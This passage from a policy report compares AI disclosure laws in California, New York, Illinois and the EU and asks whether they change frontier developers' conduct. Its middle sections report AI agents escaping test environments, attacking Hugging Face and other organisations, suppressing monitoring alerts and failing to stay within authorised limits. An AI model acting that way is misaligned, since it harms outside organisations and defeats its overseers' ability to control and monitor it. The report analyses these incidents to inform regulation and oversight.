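- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm, which leaves out many alarming events. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). When an attack like this injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the developer has to report it only if it meets the narrow conditions for deception. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that this is why advocates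 of tighter regulation want a lower threshold.

Members of the public can report incidents to the office but cannot read developers' reports, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. This report may show how many incidents there were, but it will not identify the developers involved.

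Officials can also hear about problems from a developer's staff. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The protection does not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper.

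Large developers must also offer these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports and update them monthly on any investigation. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Enforcement in California

SB 53 does not require developers to have anyone outside the company verify what they publish. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Large developers must report how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but the law sets no minimum.

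The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements. It covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and what a large developer says about compliance with its own framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, depending on how serious the violation is. The maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. California can also use older, more general laws. When it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026, it alleged public nuisance and unfair business practices, the Los Angeles Times reports.

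### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one that closely follows SB 53, with almost the same thresholds, framework and transparency report contents. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027.

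New York gives developers less time to report a critical safety incident. They have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers have to pay for the office's work and file a statement every two years that identifies the company and its main owners. For a privately held company, the main owners are everyone with a stake of at least 5 per cent.

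Under the RAISE Act, the office can also write regulations and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore ask for more standardised figures without passing another law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike California's law, the act has no section on whistleblowers.

Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) has the same basic structure and a 72-hour deadline, but it also requires an annual independent audit. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The penalties match New York's, and only Illinois's attorney general can enforce the act.

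The auditor examines whether a large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, which includes following its own framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and may see unredacted documents. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe or whether the developer chose sensible danger thresholds, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it.

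The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general can request the report, but the developer may redact their version too.

Illinois also requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. A researcher could then collect every developer's summaries automatically, although the results in them would still come from different tests.

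According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027, when developers must also begin filing a company disclosure statement with the state. The requirements for frameworks and audits take effect in January 2028. The law firm argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer the same models nationwide.

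### Training data and the European Union

A separate California law, AB 2013, has required AI developers since 1 January 2026 to publish information about the data they used to train their models (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). It covers generative AI systems (those that produce text, images or other content) released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers have to post the documentation before they make a system or a substantial modification available (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). A small firm with an image generator therefore has to describe its training data even if it is far below SB 53's thresholds. But these descriptions give little idea of what a model can do or how its developer controls it.

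Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the American laws because both make developers assess and disclose how they manage risk. The EU act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, give information to companies that build products on the models, and supply technical documentation to the EU's AI Office on request.

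The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Much of the information goes to officials and business customers, because the act does not require the developer to publish its risk assessments.

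The table compares who sees what under each law.

| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | No compulsory audit, but the attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same | No compulsory audit, but a new office reviews incident reports and can write rules |
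| Illinois SB 315 (2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | The same as in California, plus a redacted audit report | The same | An independent auditor every year |
| California AB 2013 (in force) | Documentation on training data | Nothing more | No compulsory audit |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of training content | Technical documentation on request, and reports of serious incidents | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |

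Under all three state frontier laws, the public can read about a developer's plans and tests, but detailed reports of what went wrong go only to officials.

### New laws on auditors

California has also started to regulate AI auditors, through two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

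While the bill was still before the legislature, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that, under the verification scheme, a state commission would write minimum standards, based on what the law already requires, and advanced standards, based on emerging best practice. Ordinary auditors could assess compliance with the minimum standards. Only auditors that met further criteria could become independent verification organisations and judge whether a system went well beyond the minimum. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a 2025 version of AB 1405 describes a state website where auditors enrol and where anyone can report misconduct by an enrolled auditor.

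As the governor's office describes them, these laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. A company could therefore keep publishing its SB 53 reports without an outside check.

### Proposals for binding standards

In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules. The California Government Operations Agency responded in November with the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which it wrote in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations are not binding and would need the legislature's approval.

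CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and the governor's office list the main proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, which developers would have to meet.
- Licensed verification organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise.
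- Developers would report more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours to report a critical one instead of 15 days.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Officials could order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

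The first proposal would let the state decide how safe a model has to be, a decision SB 53 leaves to companies. The emergency power would go further. UA.News reports that officials could use it only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court.

The verifiers would also give regulators their unredacted findings, whereas Illinois lets a developer redact the audit report it shows the state. The Californian report suggests that officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose who checks them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

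The proposal on computing power is unusual because it would have developers disclose a quantity. If they had to publish it, readers could see whether one company was automating its research faster than another, and whether the amount was rising from year to year. But this would work only if the state defined what counts. Otherwise, one company might include every chip that runs a coding assistant, while another might include only the chips used for experiments that AI systems designed and ran themselves.

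Legislators can introduce bills based on the report when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override many of these rules, because a valid federal law takes precedence over a conflicting state law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. But there was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the beginning of December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

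Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes three attempts by the Trump administration to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a group of government lawyers to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national law. In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal regulation already overrides some state rules. None of these is a statute, and none has repealed the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

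The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would stop states from imposing further substantive duties on AI developers for incident reports, outside audits or risk disclosure, which are the main subjects of the state laws.

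Trahan has since proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the bill's chances of passing, but President Trump could still veto it.

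It may be hard to decide which state laws are stricter than a federal one. Suppose a federal law required annual audits but gave developers ten days to report an incident. New York's law would be stricter on incidents and weaker on audits, so a court might have to compare the two laws duty by duty. Trahan published an outline of her version on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

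## Have disclosure rules changed what AI developers do?

There is some evidence on what AI developers publish, less on whether they comply with disclosure rules, and very little on whether the rules have made them more careful. A developer can publish more, or comply fully with a disclosure law, without building and testing its models any more safely, just as a food maker can print an accurate trans fat figure without making its biscuits healthier. The older disclosure laws earned their reputation because producers changed their conduct, for example by changing recipes and running cleaner factories.

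### Publishing more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023, is the longest-running record of what developers publish. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about a company and its main model, such as whether the company says where its training data came from or how much computing power it used. Each yes earns a point, so the score measures how much a company publishes, not whether its model is safe.

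Six companies appear in all three of the editions published by the end of 2025.

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40 |

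Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For the second, they kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to submit reports, and the average company disclosed new information on about 17 of the questions. Developers published more because they were ranked, or simply because they were asked, without any law requiring it.

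The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers revised the questions, adding new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. Some of the drop came from these harder questions. But every company faced the same ones, and Meta lost 29 points while Anthropic lost 5, so some companies had become more secretive than others.

IBM scored 95 in that edition, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Most large frontier developers scored in between. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see little to gain from a high one.

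The December 2025 edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law made developers more open. It can serve as a baseline if later editions keep enough of the same questions.

### Complying with the rules

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how many developers have met SB 53's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports since January 2026, and the law does not require anyone to produce one. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

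In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in its framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had read the company's documents, made an early allegation that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

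OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In its view, the framework requires those safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

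Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have cleared up the doubt before the release. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

Publication helped in this episode because outsiders could compare OpenAI's promise with its account of what it had done, and OpenAI had to defend the difference in public. But OpenAI had also written the promise, interpreted it, and decided whether the model met the condition. A developer that does all three will rarely find itself in breach. Now that such promises are legally binding, developers' lawyers also have a reason to make the next version vaguer.

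The evidence on AB 2013, California's training-data law, is even thinner. Citing the record of food labels as a warning, Shen and colleagues identify three common gaps in disclosure rules of this kind. The required facts may not serve the rule's stated purpose, officials may not enforce the requirement, and accurate disclosures may still change neither developers' practices nor public understanding. If they are right, a developer could publish every document AB 2013 requires without changing how it collects data.

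### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models' abilities become. It originally included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

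Publishing the pledge did not stop Anthropic from changing it, but journalists reported the change within days, and critics could quote the old text. If the pledge had been in an internal manual, Anthropic could have deleted it without anyone outside noticing.

SB 53 also did little to prevent the change. Anthropic had published a separate framework for complying with the law in December 2025, so the law may never have bound it to the pledge in its older policy. Even if it had, SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

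Publicity may still have restrained Anthropic somewhat. The company kept the pledge for more than two years, perhaps partly because it expected criticism if it dropped it. But a promise to pause barely constrains a company until it is close to having to pause, so those two years are weak evidence of restraint. The new version promises less about what Anthropic will do, but it commits the company to report more about risk through new Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, which describe its plans and its assessment of the dangers.

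### Who disclosed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later.

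Facts about this attack and others like it came out over the next four months.

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has been attacked |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own AI was responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic says its models broke into three outside organisations |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, publish their own |
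| 4 September | Reuters links OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing such incidents |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts |
| 16 November | California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing |

SB 53 did not require the 21 July announcement. California officials said the attack fell below the law's threshold for a reportable incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Mission Local, which published the article, adds that the law also did not cover the German incident or the later ones involving Anthropic and Meta.

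Even a lower threshold would not have brought an early warning in this case, because OpenAI did not discover the attack until its victim did. And since incident reports are confidential, the public would still have had to learn about the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI or a journalist.

When California's SB 53 became law, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says California should have adopted his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs."

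### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It promised tighter controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and more money for stopping misbehaviour quickly, the Los Angeles Times reports. For two weeks, it also paused the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

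In September OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and testing its most capable models whenever they could use outside tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to a new incident on 20 September, although the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Soon afterwards OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

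These are changes in conduct, and they put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since a company that stops training gives its rivals time to catch up. SB 53 did not require any of them. OpenAI's managers probably made them because they were alarmed that their agents had attacked a real company and that they had missed it. But they made all these decisions after the attack became public, while customers, journalists and officials were watching. A company that had discovered the same failure in private might have done less.

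Publicity better explains the disclosure framework of 16 September. OpenAI published the framework less than two weeks after Reuters had connected the company to the German website, and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain." Until then, OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The timing does not prove that the report on the website prompted the framework, which OpenAI may already have been drafting.

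In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would cover attacks much like the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI had previously opposed the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

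The company may have sincerely changed its mind, but it also had a commercial reason. It had already promised to spend more on monitoring, and an amendment would make its competitors do the same.

It is too early to say whether OpenAI's models have become safer to test. The new incidents that came to light in September and October could mean that the first safeguards were inadequate, or that OpenAI was catching problems it would once have missed.

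### California's lawsuit

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, in the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its experiments.

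Bonta relies on two older laws. His first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the second, he alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither the complaint's caption, which cites the statutes behind these claims, nor the opening summary of the state's case mentions SB 53. The act could still support the case indirectly, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was unlawful.

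The choice is striking because some of the allegations resemble conduct that SB 53 prohibits, such as making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or ignoring a published framework. The penalties under the older law also look much smaller. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, but other ways of counting violations could make it far higher.

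However, the older laws let Bonta seek remedies that may matter more to OpenAI than a fine. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Under those laws, he also doesn't have to show that the attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the attorney general (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

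The state's account of OpenAI's openness is very different. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a lot about the incidents it chooses to discuss while withholding the full list. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

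OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. The public learned the number from a lawsuit, although SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months.

Because OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its experiments closely, the state can argue in its suit that the company deceived people. The risk of such suits should make developers more careful to do what they say, but it could also lead them to say less. SB 53's minimum requirements would do little to prevent that.

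### What a proper test would need

No study has yet isolated the effect of SB 53, AB 2013 or any other new AI disclosure law on how safely developers behave. Supporters of SB 53 mostly defend its design. For example, Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for leaving room to experiment, but doesn't show that developers have become more careful.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a more modest purpose for the law, which is to generate evidence that helps governments write better rules later. SB 53 could achieve that even if developers changed nothing. But it did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year, and the Carnegie report itself says California still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (One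 of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

Measuring SB 53's effect on conduct would require a comparison group. Developers just below the law's thresholds might serve, but there are very few of them. Suppose a study compares three developers covered by the law with three that are not. The most convincing pattern would be for all three covered developers to improve more than any of the others. But there are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so this would happen by chance 5 per cent of the time even if the law did nothing.

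Comparing states will not help much either, because Californians and Texans use the same AI models, whereas Los Angeles and Orange County had different restaurants. A developer that improves its testing because of one state's law improves the product everywhere. The different starting dates in California, New York and Illinois therefore give researchers a series of before-and-after comparisons with no group unaffected by the laws, and big events such as the Hugging Face attack will fall in between.

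The number of reported incidents would also be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose a developer loses control of its agents 40 times in a year and notices a quarter of the cases, so it reports 10. The next year it improves both its safeguards and its monitoring. It loses control 20 times and notices 80 per cent of the cases, so it reports 16. Reports have risen by 60 per cent even though the number of incidents has halved.

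Some other measures would be more useful:

- **Delay.** The number of days between an incident and its disclosure, including incidents from before 2026 that came to light later.
- **Repeated outside tests.** The results when independent evaluators run the same tests on each company's new models, with the same access every time.
- **Effort before release.** How long each company tests a model and how many staff do the testing, recorded in the same way before and after a rule changes.
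- **Reports from victims.** Intrusions that other organisations trace to AI agents, whether or not the developer has noticed.

The last of these would provide data that doesn't come from the firms under study, as the water samples did for fracking. It would still miss attacks that nobody detected or could trace to a developer.

California's anonymised summaries of incident reports, due from 2027, will give outsiders some information, but not enough to tell whether the companies under most scrutiny improved the most. The state could let researchers study the original reports under a duty of confidentiality, as Jin and Leslie studied restaurants' tax returns. The researchers would also need records from before 2026, which only the developers have.

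## Which lessons from the older laws hold for frontier AI?

Nobody has measured whether SB 53 makes developers more careful, so people who want to keep, amend or replace it have to rely partly on evidence from other industries. They disagree about how much disclosure can help when the harm is a rare catastrophe.

### The case for disclosure first

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three research leaders to advise California on governing advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents their group's conclusions. The group took no side on any bill, but its "trust but verify" approach became the basis for expanding SB 53, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

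The report's argument starts from the fact that companies know things outsiders don't. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while publicly stressing doubt. The first American warning label, in 1966, carried a single mild line that the industry had lobbied for in place of something stronger. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception, and in 1998 the companies agreed to a settlement worth an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers likewise predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Governments might have acted sooner if the law had required these companies to publish their research and let outsiders check it.

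Bommasani and colleagues think AI companies could disclose much more with little extra work, because they already produce most of the information for their own use. Their rivals often know it anyway, and disclosure in the industry is so immature that companies could improve it without giving up much speed or secrecy. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers scored an average of 31 per cent for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for disclosing how their models affect people once released.

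The report favours public disclosure in most cases, because journalists, academics and other citizens often notice harms before officials do. If outsiders can see and verify each company's safety practices, they can spot a careless one, and companies have a reason to compete on safety.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, also argues that disclosure gives a government evidence while it decides when to legislate. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting leaves people exposed. The Reason Foundation also likes SB 53 for producing data before California writes stricter rules. But it warns that developers' quarterly risk summaries could become a formality, and that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations will go out of date. It estimates that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a developer four years from now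 could use an eighth of the computing power to match a model that only just meets the threshold today, and SB 53 would not cover the new model.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure is not enough, and also want independent verification, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system. California's legislators dropped mandatory audits from SB 53, so the law is a test of only part of their proposal.

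The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because the tobacco companies hid what they knew, while OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. Developers cannot disclose problems they have not found, so a disclosure law for AI may do more good by making them look for problems, as the Toxics Release Inventory did when it made factories add up their emissions.

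### The case that disclosure is symbolic

The three gaps that Shen and colleagues identified in rules on training data also appear in SB 53.

| Gap | Training data, as Shen and colleagues see it | The same gap in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the disclosed facts don't serve the law's purpose | People who want to know whether a model learned from their personal data need a way to search that data, but AB 2013 requires only a general description | People who want to know which developer is safest need comparable results, but each developer chooses its own tests |
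| Enforcement: nobody ensures that the facts are complete and true | AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and admitting to using copyrighted work may cost a developer more than staying silent | The attorney general can sue, but no official routinely checks the reports |
| Impact: accurate facts change nothing | If every good model learned from copyrighted text, customers have no better one to choose | If every leading developer's agents sometimes escape, customers have no safer ones to choose |

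Companies may also comply in ways that make the information less useful. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly list every imaginable risk in every report. Readers would learn little from such reports, just as Californians learn little from the cancer warnings posted in car parks.

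Shen and colleagues evidently favour disclosure in principle but doubt the rules that legislators have written so far. They recommend giving each rule one clear purpose, standardising the format, and writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret the data. Five of them also contributed to the California Report, including Daniel Ho, who re-examined the Los Angeles restaurant grades.

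### The case for safety standards

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. The law sets no test that a model must pass before release and gives injured people no right to sue. The essay attributes this to politics, since disclosure burdens powerful companies somewhat but leaves them free to sell what they like.

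SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes, but the developer still decides what to promise in it.

The essay points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity, which shows only that disclosure did not solve the whole problem. Trans fat labels did not end heart disease either, but they probably helped remove one of its causes.

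The nature of the harm is a better reason to want standards. Every gram of trans fat that a baker removed did some good, and a baker who was slow to change could still catch up. But an AI developer that halves its chance of causing a catastrophe may still be imposing a risk that the people exposed would never accept, and fixing the fault after a catastrophe will not undo the damage.

The Governor of California's office makes a similar argument for the state-set standards and compulsory testing proposed in November 2026. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments, and companies' efforts to have AI build its own successors. If people can no longer follow how the technology is developing, officials who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act.

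The main difficulty is knowing what standards to set. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that specific rules quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply. More detailed rules could follow as knowledge improves. They assume, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules.

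Their approach would require more of developers than SB 53, which doesn't require any official to decide whether a framework is good enough. A state could therefore go beyond disclosure without first specifying the tests every model must pass.

### Harms too rare to count

The older laws are a better guide if frontier AI resembles the industries where disclosure worked. Six conditions seemed likely to help disclosure work: a harm that can be counted, a firm that can be blamed for it, a fix the firm can afford, an audience with the power to put pressure on the firm, outside checks on what the firm discloses, and a threat of regulation.

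The first is a serious problem for AI, because SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, which should be rare. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any given year. The expected number over five years is

10 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The chance that no disaster happens is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. In that case all ten developers have perfect records, so nobody can rank them.

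A dangerous developer would be hard to spot from its record, even if it were much worse than the rest. A developer with a 5 per cent risk of disaster each year has a 77 per cent chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 95 per cent for a developer with a 1 per cent risk. Someone who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind should still put the chance that it is the dangerous kind at 45 per cent after five years without a disaster.

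Aviation regulators face the same problem because crashes are rare, so they also collect reports of less serious events. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the Federal Aviation Administration. AI regulators would similarly have to count precursors, which are events that share some causes with disasters but happen more often.

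A precursor is useful only to the extent that it shares causes with the more serious harm. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, the incident may reveal weaknesses that could one day let a more capable agent do far more damage. But it is little evidence of whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. SB 53 covers both dangers, so a single figure would not be enough.

### Designing one entry

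A useful entry for a transparency report might be the number of unauthorised actions on outside systems per million agent-hours. The state would have to define this measure in some detail.

| Part of the entry | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent enters, alters or disables an outside computer system without permission, or tries to |
| Unit | One event for each organisation affected by each test or task, with the number of agents involved shown separately |
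| Severity | Separate counts for failed attempts, successful entry and damage |
| Agent-hour | One agent running for one hour with tools that let it reach outside systems |
| Setting | Separate figures for testing, the developer's own work and customers' work |
| Timing | Every quarter, adding events discovered late to the quarter in which they happened |

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, reports 40 events in 20 million agent-hours, and a rival reports 45 in 10 million. Their rates are 2.0 and 4.5 events per million agent-hours. If the events are independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 1.4 to 2.6 and 3.2 to 5.8. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so readers could rank the two developers after one quarter.

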